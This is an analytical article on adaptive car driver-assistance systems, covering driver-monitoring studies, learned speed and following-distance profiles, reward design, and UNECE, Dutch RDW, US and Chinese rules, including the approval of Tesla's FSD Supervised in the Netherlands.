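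*Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, IIHS's paper on the survey, says that the drivers who get many alerts are probably the ones who would benefit most from them. An assistant that reduced its alerts for anyone who got too many would take help away from these drivers first. The paper instead recommends helping drivers understand what the system detects.

### Does stricter monitoring work?

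The Tesla study provides some evidence that it does. Escalated alerts and lockouts both became much rarer within a month. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, but even that driver responded faster over the weeks. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on during at least one of those trips, which suggests that slowing the car without also locking them out would not have been enough.

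The same study shows the limits of this evidence, because drivers learned to satisfy a check that measured steering force. IIHS's Harkey said of the two 2024 studies that "if you train them to think that paying attention means nudging the steering wheel", they will do just that. A camera check that requires drivers to look at the road for two full seconds might teach a more useful habit, but they could also learn to stare ahead while thinking about something else. Mueller and colleagues suspect that earlier alerts and faster escalation would leave less time for distraction, but say this needs testing.

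Researchers could run that test by lending identical cars to two randomly chosen groups of drivers, with one group's cars set to a five-second limit and a 0.2-second reset and the other's set to Euro NCAP's limits. They could then compare where drivers look over whole trips, including when no alert is near, and how quickly they respond when they need to intervene. Until somebody does this, it seems reasonable to prefer the stricter limits, since the weaker ones have already failed in a way that the stricter ones address. The stricter limits would mean more alerts, and probably more annoyed drivers.

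Mueller and colleagues also suggest adapting the safeguards to the individual. A car could take account of how often a driver has triggered alerts, how far those alerts escalated and what the driver did afterwards. Someone who repeatedly looks away would get earlier warnings and a quicker lockout.

### When the assistant learns from an inattentive driver

An assistant that learns what is normal for its driver can treat a bad habit as harmless. If it warns only when the share of time spent looking away rises ten percentage points above the previous week's average, a driver who goes from 10% to 30% over ten weeks, two points at a time, will never trigger it. Fixing the average after the first week would mean the assistant warns that driver, but drivers like the third Volvo group, who were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start, wouldn't get a warning until about 40%. Euro NCAP's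 limit of ten seconds in 30, or about 33%, doesn't change with the driver's habits.

The assistant could also learn the wrong lesson from the driver's responses. Tesla's drivers ended about two-thirds of alerts by nudging the wheel. An assistant that counted each nudge as a success would rate its alerts as highly effective, even though people watched the road no more after a first-stage reminder than before it. It should judge an alert by what the driver does in the next ten seconds or so, including where they look, not by whether the alert stopped.

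Some drivers are also harder to track than others. When researchers coded the Tesla videos, they couldn't determine where the driver was looking in about a third of the first-stage reminders, often because of sunglasses or darkness. A car's infrared camera may do better than people watching ordinary video, but glasses, eye shape, make-up or an unusual seating position could still make it less accurate for some drivers. Tests with the European Commission's default driver, who wears no glasses, would not reveal this.

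A small difference in accuracy can have a large effect if the timer resets too easily. Suppose the software checks the driver's gaze five times a second, and a single "on the road" reading resets a five-second timer. A driver who looks away for the full five seconds gets an alert on time only if all 25 readings are correct. If the software misreads 1% of them, the alert comes on time 78% of the time. If it misreads 5%, perhaps because of reflections on the driver's glasses, that falls to 28%. These figures assume that errors are independent, whereas real errors probably come in runs. In either case, it would help to require a longer look at the road before the timer resets.

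Errors in the other direction cause false alerts, and if the driver ignores them, an adaptive assistant may give fewer real alerts. The driver with reflective glasses could then have less protection than other drivers, for reasons unrelated to their driving.

The assistant should therefore treat an unclear gaze reading as missing information, not as evidence of attention or distraction. UNECE already requires that a Level 2 system switch on only if it can monitor the driver's engagement, and that the car stay in its lane if the system temporarily can't determine whether the driver is looking away. If these rules are applied strictly, some people will buy a car whose assistance often doesn't work for them. That is unfair to them, and a good reason for makers to test the camera on many more kinds of faces, but it is safer than running the assistance on a guess about whether the driver is paying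 attention.

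## What limits should hold on what the assistant learns after sale?

Suppose a driver presses the accelerator every morning to reach 100 km/h on a country road where the limit is 80. An assistant that averages its planned speed with the driver's, as Porsche's experimental function does, plans 90 km/h after one drive and 95 after two. The driver presses the pedal less and is probably pleased, but the car now breaks the speed limit by itself. If a car doing 80 km/h brakes at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay, it stops in about 57 metres. A car doing 95 would still be travelling at about 58 km/h after the same distance.

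Averaging never raises the planned speed above the speed the driver reaches. But some drivers have no particular speed in mind and like to go faster than the car does.

| Drives completed | Plan if the driver always goes to 100 km/h | Plan if the driver always adds 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 110 |
| 5 | 99.4 | 130 |

After one drive, the assistant can't tell these two drivers apart. The software doesn't average changes to the set speed, so a driver who sets 100 km/h with the lever gets 100 km/h on the next trip.

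### Do the rules already forbid a learned speed of 95?

For Level 2 cars, UNECE rules mostly prevent the assistant from learning to exceed the speed limit. They forbid a system that lets the driver set a default offset above the detected limit. A carmaker could argue that the driver never set a learned speed, such as 95, but other clauses leave little room for this. The system may assist only up to a maximum that comes from the detected limit or from a speed the driver has set, and it must return to that maximum after the driver overrides it with the accelerator. The driver can still accelerate to 100 or set 100 temporarily, but the assistant can't learn from this to choose 95 later.

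These rules apply to systems that assist with both steering and speed. Porsche's function controls only speed, so the rules don't cover it. The extra stopping distance is the same for both kinds of system, so a developer should apply the ban to both.

Drivers who object that everyone on their road drives at 90 can still press the accelerator themselves. That requires a decision on each trip, whereas a learned offset keeps the car above the limit even when the driver isn't thinking about speed.

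### Fixed bounds outside the learned part

The most dependable safeguard is a limit in separate software that learning can't change. For speed, this software could take the lowest of three values:

v = min(v_learned, v_limit, √(a × R)).

Here v_limit is the detected speed limit, R is the radius of the bend ahead, and a is the highest sideways acceleration the maker permits. For cars, UNECE normally caps a at 3 m/s², which gives about 70 km/h in a 125-metre bend. On the straight country road, the car would plan 80 km/h every morning, whatever the driver did the day before.

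This works even if the learned part is a neural network that nobody can interpret, because engineers can check the final step separately. But the driver has to keep pressing the pedal, and the bound depends on accurate inputs. If the camera misses a 50 km/h sign, the car may continue at 80. Settings that are each within bounds can also be dangerous together, such as a speed of 80 km/h and a one-second gap in heavy rain.

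The software should also limit the value it stores. Otherwise that value could keep rising above the cap to 95, and the car would drive at 95 as soon as a map error raised the limit to 100.

### Which overrides should count?

Schwager and colleagues suggest that the assistant learn only from repeated overrides, so that an accidental press doesn't change the speed it chooses on later drives. In earlier work, the group's software distinguished overrides that drivers had to make from voluntary ones in recordings from real roads.

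Suppose the assistant changes its plan for a place only if the driver overrides it there on at least three of five trips. If irrelevant presses happen there on 5% of trips, independently, they have about a 0.1% chance of changing the plan over five trips. An assistant that learned from every press would have a 23% chance of learning from at least one irrelevant press over the same five trips.

The rule slows learning, since a driver who deliberately overrides the car on 60% of trips has only a 68% chance of reaching three overrides in the first five trips. Irrelevant overrides can also be consistent, for example if roadworks make the driver brake at the same place for a month. And the rule doesn't filter out speeding, because a driver who goes to 100 every morning does so consistently and on purpose.

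### When to return to the standard settings

If a teenager borrows the family car and the assistant keeps using a parent's profile, a novice gets a following distance learned from someone with 30 years' experience. The assistant should load a profile only when it recognises the driver, perhaps from a phone or the cabin camera. It should use the standard settings for anyone else, and when the driver model's recent predictions have been poor. If it can't identify which of two family members is driving, it could use the more cautious value for each setting rather than an average of the two profiles, which might suit neither person.

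Returning to standard settings can also surprise drivers. A driver who is used to the car slowing early for a certain bend may brake too late when it doesn't. The assistant should therefore normally switch profiles before the trip begins and tell the driver. UNECE already requires a Level 2 system to be off whenever the driver starts the car, so a natural time for this check is when the driver turns the system on. If doubts arise during the trip, the assistant should keep any learned setting that is more cautious than the standard one.

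### A profile the driver can see and erase

Many participants in Porsche's study wanted to know why the car was driving at a particular speed. An assistant could list in ordinary language what it has learned, such as "slower in this bend because you braked here on four trips", with a button to delete each entry. A driver whose foot slipped could correct the mistake immediately instead of retraining the car over several trips. A full reset would let an owner clear the profile before selling the car.

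UNECE requires a limited version of this idea for following distance. A car can comply by displaying the current setting whenever the system is active, or by telling the driver at the first activation of each trip if the setting is below two seconds.

A long list of what the assistant has learned takes attention to read, so it should be available only when the car is parked. Some profiles are also hard to explain, such as the two numbers that DeCastro and colleagues' network used to describe a driver. If the list includes "95 km/h on this road" with a button to raise it, the maker has reintroduced the default offset that UNECE forbids. Drivers should be able to delete an entry or make it more cautious, but any increase should stay within the fixed bounds.

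### Warnings that personalisation cannot switch off

An assistant should be free to warn the driver early but should never delay a warning beyond the legal deadline. It should also not alter automatic emergency braking. UNECE prohibits an active Level 2 system from switching off or suppressing that braking.

The compulsory warnings can also help correct an assistant that has wrongly inferred that its driver ignores alerts. Even after it stops giving its own alerts, it can record how the driver responds to the compulsory ones. This evidence is imperfect because a driver who responds to a late, loud warning might ignore an early chime.

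The disadvantage is that the assistant can't learn to suppress false warnings, however annoying they are. UNECE lets drivers permanently silence the signal for a change in speed limit, but an assistant shouldn't make that choice for them just because they have ignored the signal a few times.

### What is the assistant rewarded for?

Within these limits, what the assistant learns depends on its reward, the score it is trained to increase. Schwager and colleagues judged their function by how satisfied drivers were and how much drivers overrode it. Those measures suited their question, and the group had found in an earlier study that drivers who overrode the car more often tended to be less satisfied. But neither measures safety. The invented figures below show how both can improve while the safety margin disappears.

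| Following distance | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Overrides per 100 km | Time to spare if the car in front brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds | 3.6 | 6 | 0.8 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 4.0 | 3 | 0.3 seconds |
| 1.0 second | 4.3 | 1 | −0.2 seconds |

The last column assumes that both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, and that the car behind starts braking 1.2 seconds after the one in front. An assistant rewarded for driver satisfaction and few overrides would choose the one-second gap, the only one of the three that ends in a crash.

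A lack of overrides is also ambiguous. Schwager and colleagues describe a robotics method, Expert Intervention Learning, that treats any stretch without an override as good behaviour and reinforces it. That is reasonable when an expert is watching the robot, but a driver may fail to override the assistant because they are reading a phone. An adaptive assistant should count the absence of an override as approval only if driver monitoring shows that the driver was watching the road, and even then the driver may have tolerated behaviour they disliked.

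The designer could subtract a penalty for risk:

reward = satisfaction − λ × overrides − μ × risk,

where λ and μ determine how much overrides and risk count. But then a large enough gain in satisfaction can still pay for a shorter gap. It is safer to set a minimum gap first and let the assistant maximise satisfaction among the gaps that remain. The developer should also track hard braking and near-crashes, which matter to cyclists and other people who never get to rate the car.

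### Should cars learn after sale at all?

Some organisations have argued that the assistant shouldn't learn after sale. The FIA (2021), the international federation of motoring clubs, listed self-learning functions in operation as "not allowed" in its position on AI in vehicles. It also wanted inspectors to be able to check throughout a car's life that valid AI software is installed.

Carmakers partly agreed. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* records that, at a UN meeting in September 2022, their international association, OICA, sided with FIA on online learning. OICA supported requiring approval for each new version of AI software that affects a vehicle's type approval, under UN Regulation 156, the rules for software updates, before it reached any cars. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, added that developers would need to freeze and test the software first.

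If the maker freezes the assistant's software before sale, every customer gets a tested version, and investigators can reproduce what it did before a crash. But a completely frozen assistant can't adapt to its driver unless the maker collects the driver's data, retrains the software and sends it back.

According to a paper on AI in automotive safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems don't learn incrementally in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which the maker must revalidate, have reassessed and deliver as a controlled update under UN Regulation 156. Yet the cruise control in some Hyundai and Kia cars learns while the owner drives. This is consistent with the paper's account only if adjusting a few settings doesn't count as retraining, or if such a cruise control isn't a regulated safety system.

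According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), the European association of parts suppliers, CLEPA, named continuous learning in an individual vehicle, as opposed to a whole fleet, as an issue that regulators still had to address.

### Is a new profile a software update?

Read literally, UN R156 probably doesn't count a change the assistant learns while driving as a software update. Glama's *UN R156*, an online copy of the regulation, describes an update as a package that moves software to a new version, which can include changing its configuration parameters. A learned following distance is arguably a configuration parameter, but when the car changes it during a drive, nobody has sent a package and the software version stays the same.

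That reading leaves a loophole. A maker that shortened the following distance in every car through an update would have to follow the update rules, but a maker whose cars all learned to shorten it by the same amount might not. The opposite reading is unworkable, because 100,000 cars that each changed their profile once a week would produce 5.2 million versions a year.

It would make more sense to base the limit on how much the car's behaviour changes. The UN's vehicle-rules forum took that approach in guidance it adopted in June 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), software updates from AI functions must not significantly modify certified functions unless those functions are certified again. But the summary gives no threshold for "significantly", and the forum's members chose to call the document guidance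 instead of a resolution.

The rules changed in 2026 but did not settle the question. A United Nations notice (2026) made amendments to UN Regulation 156 binding from 4 June on countries that apply the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), the amendments update the rules for software identification numbers, which identify the approved software in a car. Such a number can identify the program in two cars but not the different habits each has learned. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UN's working group on AI in vehicles got another year to finish its reference document, now due in June 2027.

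### Approving a range and testing its extremes

As a middle course, the authority could approve a range for each setting before sale. The assistant could then learn freely within the range, and the maker would need a new approval to go beyond it. UNECE already tests following distance in a similar way. Testers use the shortest distance available if a Level 2 car remembers the driver's choice from one trip to the next, and the default distance if the car resets each time. Makers must also declare the range over which the system controls each output.

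Testing combinations of extreme settings becomes harder as the number of settings grows. Five settings with two extremes each have 32 combinations. UNECE requires at least two runs of each basic test, so a single scenario would need at least 64 runs. Developers would have to simulate most combinations and test the worst ones on a track.

Testers need to try some settings between the extremes of what the assistant can learn, because a middle setting could fail even if both extremes pass. Suppose the assistant learns how strongly to help with steering. With very weak help, the driver knows to steer, and with very strong help, the car stays in its lane. With medium help, the driver may expect the car to take a bend that it can't manage.

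They should also limit how quickly a setting can change. Gaps of 2.0 and 1.4 seconds might both be safe for a driver who is used to them, but a car that switched from one to the other overnight could surprise the driver. A limit of 0.1 seconds a week would spread the change over six weeks. The assistant should still be able to lengthen the gap faster.

For a fair test, the authority must be able to load a chosen profile and stop the assistant from learning. Otherwise, the second run tests a slightly different assistant from the first. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an April 2026 proposal to amend UN Regulation 171 would clarify the repeatability required of algorithms that don't follow fixed rules.

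Approving a range seems the best option for a few settings with clear meanings, such as following distance or how early an alert comes. It doesn't work for the internal numbers of a neural network, because a small change in one could greatly change how the car drives. If the network itself learns, the maker should freeze it, test it and release it as an update.

### What a driver's profile reveals

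The profile of the driver who goes to 100 every morning is partly a record of where they speed. A fuller profile might also show when they leave for work, how often they seem drowsy and whether they use hand controls. An insurer or employer could find this information very useful.

General Motors has already sold similar data. According to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026), a *New York Times* investigation found that the company had sold data on customers in its OnStar Smart Driver programme without their consent, including their locations and how often they sped or braked hard. Data brokers could resell the data to insurers, which could then charge riskier drivers more. GM ended the programme less than two months after the *Times* article appeared.

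The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that GM had also used a misleading process to sign people up. Its order, finalised in January 2026, bans GM from giving location and driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with some exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. US customers must be able to request a copy of their data and ask GM to delete it. The order applies only to GM, so it doesn't stop other carmakers from selling what their assistants learn.

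In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation covers any profile linked to an identifiable driver. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, adopted guidelines on connected vehicles in 2021. They call for special care with location data and with data that could reveal traffic offences. A learned speed of 95 km/h on a particular 80 km/h road falls into both categories. The guidelines also recommend processing personal data inside the car where possible.

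A driver's profile is harder to sell or steal if it stays in the car, and a reset can then erase the only copy. But the maker can't see when a profile has become dangerous. The car could check for this itself, by comparing its adaptive alerts with the alerts the fixed version would have given, and report only the result. The maker could then investigate without learning where the driver had been. After a serious crash, investigators would need the profile itself, so the car should save a copy before further learning changes it.

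## What do authorities require before sale and watch afterwards?

In Europe, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before selling a Level 2 system and must keep reporting on the system afterwards. UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for both. It covers in detail how the car steers, brakes and monitors the driver, but it has no test of whether an assistant has learned the right things about the driver.

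### Audit, tests and monitoring

As part of approval, the authority audits the maker's safety case, which explains how the system stays safe both when a part fails and when everything works as designed. The system must be free of "unreasonable risk", which UNECE defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations. The maker hands over a formal set of documents but can keep confidential analysis on its own premises, where the authority may inspect it. The maker must keep both available for at least ten years after production ends.

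The documents have to list every input the system uses and describe how each affects its behaviour. A learned driver profile seems to count as an input, so an auditor could ask how far a profile can shorten the following distance, or what the car does if it loads the wrong profile. But UNECE gives the auditor no standard for judging the answers.

The authority also tests the car on a track and on public roads. The wording of a requirement determines how strictly the authority applies it. A system that "shall" do something must always do it, while one that "shall aim to" do it may sometimes fail, for example because of an outside disturbance. "Shall be designed to" marks behaviour that tests can't fully verify, so the authority examines the design too. If a system doesn't meet a "shall aim to" or "shall be designed to" requirement, the maker must explain why and show that the risk is still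 reasonable. The maker may add simulation results if it can show that the simulation is credible.

Once the car is on sale, the maker has to monitor it and report to the authority.

| When | What the maker reports |
|---|---|
| As soon as practical | Any crash it learns of that injured somebody badly enough to need medical help, or set off an airbag or similar device, if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before |
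| As soon as possible after that | Whether the crash was related to the system and, if the system was a likely cause, what the maker will change |
| At least once a year | The number of such crashes |
| | The number of cars with the system, and the distance driven with it active and on standby |
| | How often cars started to stop themselves because the driver didn't respond |
| | How often the system switched itself off, and why |
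| | The share of distance driven with the driver's set speed above the detected limit |

If a crash calls for a fix, the authority must tell its counterparts in other countries. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the countries that apply the regulation have since added guidance on sharing this information through a common database, and all 41 present voted for it.

The yearly figures would show little about an adaptive assistant because they don't include the number of alerts. A car that had wrongly stopped alerting its driver might not stand out until it crashed. The authority and the maker can agree on extra items, and the most useful would be each car's own comparison of its adaptive alerts with fixed ones.

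Another gap appears when the maker stops building the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany pointed out in May 2026 that some duties in UN Regulation 171 last only until production ends, including the yearly report and a check every three years that the maker still manages safety properly. Germany asked what legal basis there was for duties after that point, and what should happen if the maker goes out of business. An adaptive assistant could keep learning for many years after production ends.

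### What changed in 2026

UN Regulation 171 now has three versions, because each series of amendments adds functions and the older versions remain in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the newest version, the second series, in June 2026. This series extends the rules to manoeuvres the car starts itself outside motorways and during hands-off driving, and it strengthens the requirements for detecting and warning inattentive drivers.

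GlobalAutoRegs reports that when the working party discussed the draft in January, Norway was concerned that the new freedoms might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. This concern is serious because when a car decides to change lanes and does so hands-free, the driver has almost nothing left to do except supervise, and the road studies by IIHS and MIT suggest that people get worse at supervising within weeks.

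China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. The chair of the group drafting the amendments replied that each phase added new uses and wasn't meant to correct safety problems. The working party's chair said that data would be welcome. In the session report, neither chair mentioned an evaluation of how the earlier rules had worked.

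A smaller package of changes to the older versions went forward in May for a vote in November 2026. One change would let drivers of cars approved under the first series take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. The proposed definition, as given by GlobalAutoRegs, requires at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions, and no junctions, railway crossings or pedestrian crossings at road level. Unlike motorways, such roads can be open to cyclists and pedestrians. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), Norway asked what the safety benefit would be, and China objected that the idea didn't fit its own road classes.

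The same package covers tests whose results can vary between runs. Software that has learned to drive from data can respond differently to a slight change in light or traffic, so a car may pass one run and fail the next. Testers then need a rule for deciding whether the car has failed. The summaries of the package don't mention cars that learn from their driver between runs.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

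On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Full Self-Driving) Supervised for use in the Netherlands. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, and RDW's head of type approvals stressed in Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026) that it only assists the driver. Neither RDW nor its Finnish counterpart describes it as learning one driver's habits, but the case is the best available guide to how an authority judges driving software that is trained on data and cannot be fully tested with a list of manoeuvres.

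RDW used an EU procedure for new technology that doesn't fit existing rules. The applicant has to show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that Tesla needed some exemptions because the law is written for separate functions, whereas this system works as a single whole. It needed others because of what the system does, such as adapting its speed to the surrounding traffic when the speed limit is uncertain.

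RDW's assessment of FSD Supervised took more than 18 months. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather, and made more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and compared test vehicles that had the system with recent Teslas that didn't. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW also told Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, at least for now.

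This is far more than a check of the maker's paperwork, and similar cars from the same maker are a much better comparison than all traffic. But RDW doesn't say who drove the test vehicles. If they were mostly Tesla's trained drivers, part of any advantage could come from the drivers. Injury crashes are also too rare for 1.8 million kilometres to show much about them, so the comparison presumably relied on smaller events, such as hard braking or drivers stepping in. RDW hasn't published the measures or results. It says that makers share commercially sensitive information during approval and that the law limits what it can disclose.

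RDW also weakened its public claim. In April it said that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance. By June it was saying the system was "at least as safe". The June claim matches what the exemption requires, while the April claim would need stronger evidence.

### What the critics asked

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) sent RDW a letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). ETSC asked for the evidence behind RDW's statement that correct use of the system improves road safety, and cited the IIHS crash research, which had found little sign of such a benefit. It also asked how the car determines that a driver's hands are ready to take the wheel, what the car does if one hand is holding a phone, and how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely on the system too much over days,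 weeks or months.

In June, RDW answered some of this by describing the tests, the comparison and the monthly reports, but it didn't discuss how drivers' attention changes over time, which matters most if the driver is the main safeguard.

Jukka Juhola, a specialist at the Finnish agency Traficom, said the system's "primary means of risk management" was for the driver to monitor it and intervene. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to find it before steering, perhaps while the system is turning it, and the unusually shaped wheel in some Teslas may be harder to grip. The owner's manual warns that the car may suddenly do something unexpected. Traficom asked whether drivers could take over in time on slippery roads and at higher speeds.

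Traficom's overall view of the system was positive. It reported that the software often made safer decisions than a human driver and reacted faster in many situations. This is consistent with its worry, because drivers tend to supervise a better system less closely.

### Are 24 million kilometres without "relevant incidents" reassuring?

In June RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". Taken at face value, this puts a limit on how often such incidents happen. If they occur independently at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in d kilometres is

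P = e^(−r × d).

This falls to 5% when r × d is about 3. So with no events in 24 million kilometres, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 per 24 million kilometres, or one per 8 million.

Whether that is good depends on what counts as an incident. Statistics Netherlands counted 675 road deaths in 2024, and motor vehicles travel very roughly 140 billion kilometres a year on Dutch roads. Police record roughly 20,000 injury crashes a year and miss many minor ones. The table uses these rounded figures.

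| | Approximate Dutch rate | Expected in 24 million km at that rate | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths | 1 per 200 million km | 0.12 | 89% |
| Recorded injury crashes | 1 per 7 million km | 3.4 | 3% |

A record without deaths would therefore be almost no evidence of safety, because even a system with the average Dutch death rate would have an 89% chance of producing one. A record without injury crashes would be mildly encouraging, but the comparison would still be generous to the system, since the national figures include old cars, motorcycles and drunk drivers, while these were recent Teslas with somebody supervising.

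RDW said that there had been no relevant incidents, but it didn't define "relevant", so its statement doesn't necessarily rule out injury crashes. The word could cover every crash with the system on, only those that meet UNECE's reporting threshold, or only those that the system caused. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* asks what the non-relevant incidents were.

Tesla's own figures suggest there were some crashes. According to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*, the company said in September that its customers had 4.1 times fewer accidents with the system than when driving manually, over 100 million kilometres in five countries between April and August. That ratio would be impossible if there had been no accidents with the system. These figures cover more countries and a longer period than RDW's, so they don't contradict RDW's, but nobody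 independent has audited them. People may also use the system mostly on easier trips, which would improve the ratio even if the software made no difference.

The distance per car is also short. The 40,000 cars covered 24 million kilometres in roughly the first two months after approval, or about 600 kilometres each. RDW did not say in its statement whether the system was active for all of that distance. Most of these drivers were still getting used to the system, and the studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers found that habits changed over the first month.

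The evidence will improve slowly as the cars cover more distance. To show in the same way that the death rate is no higher than the Dutch average, they would need to drive about 600 million kilometres without a death. Tesla said in September that its European customers were covering more than a million kilometres a day with the system, so this would take up to 20 months, during which the software would change several times. Meanwhile, RDW could publish its definition of a relevant incident and the number of crashes of each kind, which seems unlikely to reveal anything about how Tesla's software works.

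### Stricter rules in November and a vote in December

The approved system has already changed in response to objections from other countries. Drivers could originally let it exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. According to Clubic, a Brussels pedestrians' association found that Teslas went over the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches it tested. Sweden asked the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed the option. Countries that had accepted the system replied that the driver is responsible for obeying the law.

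RDW then approved a version that can exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, as UA.News' *Tesla limits driver-assistance speeding in Europe* reports. On a road with an 80 km/h limit, the car can now go up to 88 instead of 120. The setting also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. That is a sensible precedent for adaptive assistants, since a driver's choice to speed on one trip doesn't carry over to the next. Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving at the same time.

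A second update, which RDW approved on 16 November, tightened the monitoring of the driver. IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* lists the changes:

- The car warns inattentive drivers earlier.
- If the driver is inattentive while the system is carrying out a manoeuvre, the car records a full strike. Tesla's software temporarily locks out drivers who are repeatedly inattentive.
- Above 130 km/h, the driver must hold the wheel.
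- The driver has to confirm any increase in the maximum speed with a control on the wheel, and a red sign flashes when the car exceeds the limit.

RDW tested the new version on its track and on public roads and found no unwanted effects. It didn't disclose some of the measures against misuse, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. The update also overhauls the underlying driving model, so the 24 million kilometres from the spring come from software that Tesla is replacing. The monthly reports will need to separate the data for each version. UNECE already requires this separation in yearly reports when a system changes significantly.

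Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval without waiting for a decision in Brussels. Eleven had done so by 19 November, when Italy joined. Together with the Netherlands, they have 28.6% of the EU's population, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. If all twelve voted in favour along with Germany and France, the total would be 14 states and 62.4% of the population, below both thresholds.

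The committee of national experts discussed the request in June and October without voting. The agenda for its next meeting includes a possible vote. The Commission has moved that meeting from 1 to 15 December, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026). Germany supports approval. France allowed road tests in September, and its testing body has been evaluating two of the cars, but TechCentral.ie reports that France won't authorise the system as it stands. If the committee rejects the request, the Danish road authority expects the Dutch approval to lapse after six months, along with the other national approvals.

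The long wait has had some value, though it may frustrate Tesla. Other authorities' questions seem to have prompted the tighter speed setting and earlier warnings, which came after RDW had already found the system safe enough. A single authority that works closely with a maker for 18 months can overlook things that a newcomer notices immediately.

### The United States and China

In the United States, no authority examines driver assistance before sale. The maker certifies that its own cars meet the safety standards. After sale, the regulator, NHTSA, collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and can require a recall. Its reporting rules cover crashes in which the system was in use within the previous 30 seconds, compared with five seconds under UNECE's rules.

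Authorities can use these powers to change a system already in use. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's checks on the driver might not be enough to prevent misuse, and sent them a software update with more alerts. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. ETSC lists two later investigations of FSD. One examines whether the system detects when glare or something else impairs its cameras and warns the driver, and the other examines traffic violations such as running red lights.

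The disadvantage is that drivers and the people around them are exposed to a fault before anyone outside the company looks for it. Makers can also loosen their own safeguards. According to UA.News, Tesla recently relaxed its reminders for American FSD drivers, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would effectively let them text at the wheel, which is illegal in 49 states. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain that statement. Meanwhile, RDW was approving stricter monitoring for Europe. RDW also warns that the American and European versions of the software aren't comparable, so a crash record in one market can't simply be applied to the other.

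Under current rules, an American maker could sell an adaptive assistant without showing anyone how it learns. NHTSA would get involved only once crashes or complaints formed a pattern. If the assistant harmed only certain kinds of drivers, the pattern might take a long time to appear.

China has moved towards more control before release. In April 2025, weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance, the industry ministry told carmakers to test such systems thoroughly. It also barred them from advertising the systems as autonomous driving, and from using software updates to test and improve them in customers' cars without approval. The restriction on updates largely rules out the kind of early release Tesla used in the United States in 2020.

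In September 2025, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, China's term for Level 2. The draft requires monitoring of drivers' hands and eyes as well as track and road tests, with a planned start of January 2027 for new models. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country was following UN Regulation 171 closely while developing its own standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, separate standards for assisted and automated parking are expected to be approved at the end of 2026 and in early 2027.

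China's limits on updates, like the UN's, leave open whether a change that the car learns by itself counts as an update.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI, including requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. AI that serves as a safety component of a product can count as high-risk, but for cars the Act leaves these matters to vehicle law. The European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain future vehicle rules, but a maker seeking approval for a Level 2 system today doesn't have to meet them directly. The Act doesn't change UN Regulation 171 either, because that regulation comes from a UN body.

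A voice assistant that only chats or plans routes may not be a safety component, but the Act generally requires its provider to make clear to the driver that they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious.

The Commission could use its future vehicle rules to require, for instance, that training data represent the drivers who will use an assistant. That would help drivers whom cameras track badly, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant's conclusion about one of them was right after six months.

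### Would any authority notice a bad driver model?

None of these regimes sets a test for a model of the individual driver. For driver monitoring, UNECE and the EU check whether a car detects that the driver is currently looking away, but they don't check whether the assistant has correctly learned how that driver responds to alerts. An auditor working under UN Regulation 171 could raise this, since the maker has to explain the system's inputs and control strategies, but another auditor might not.

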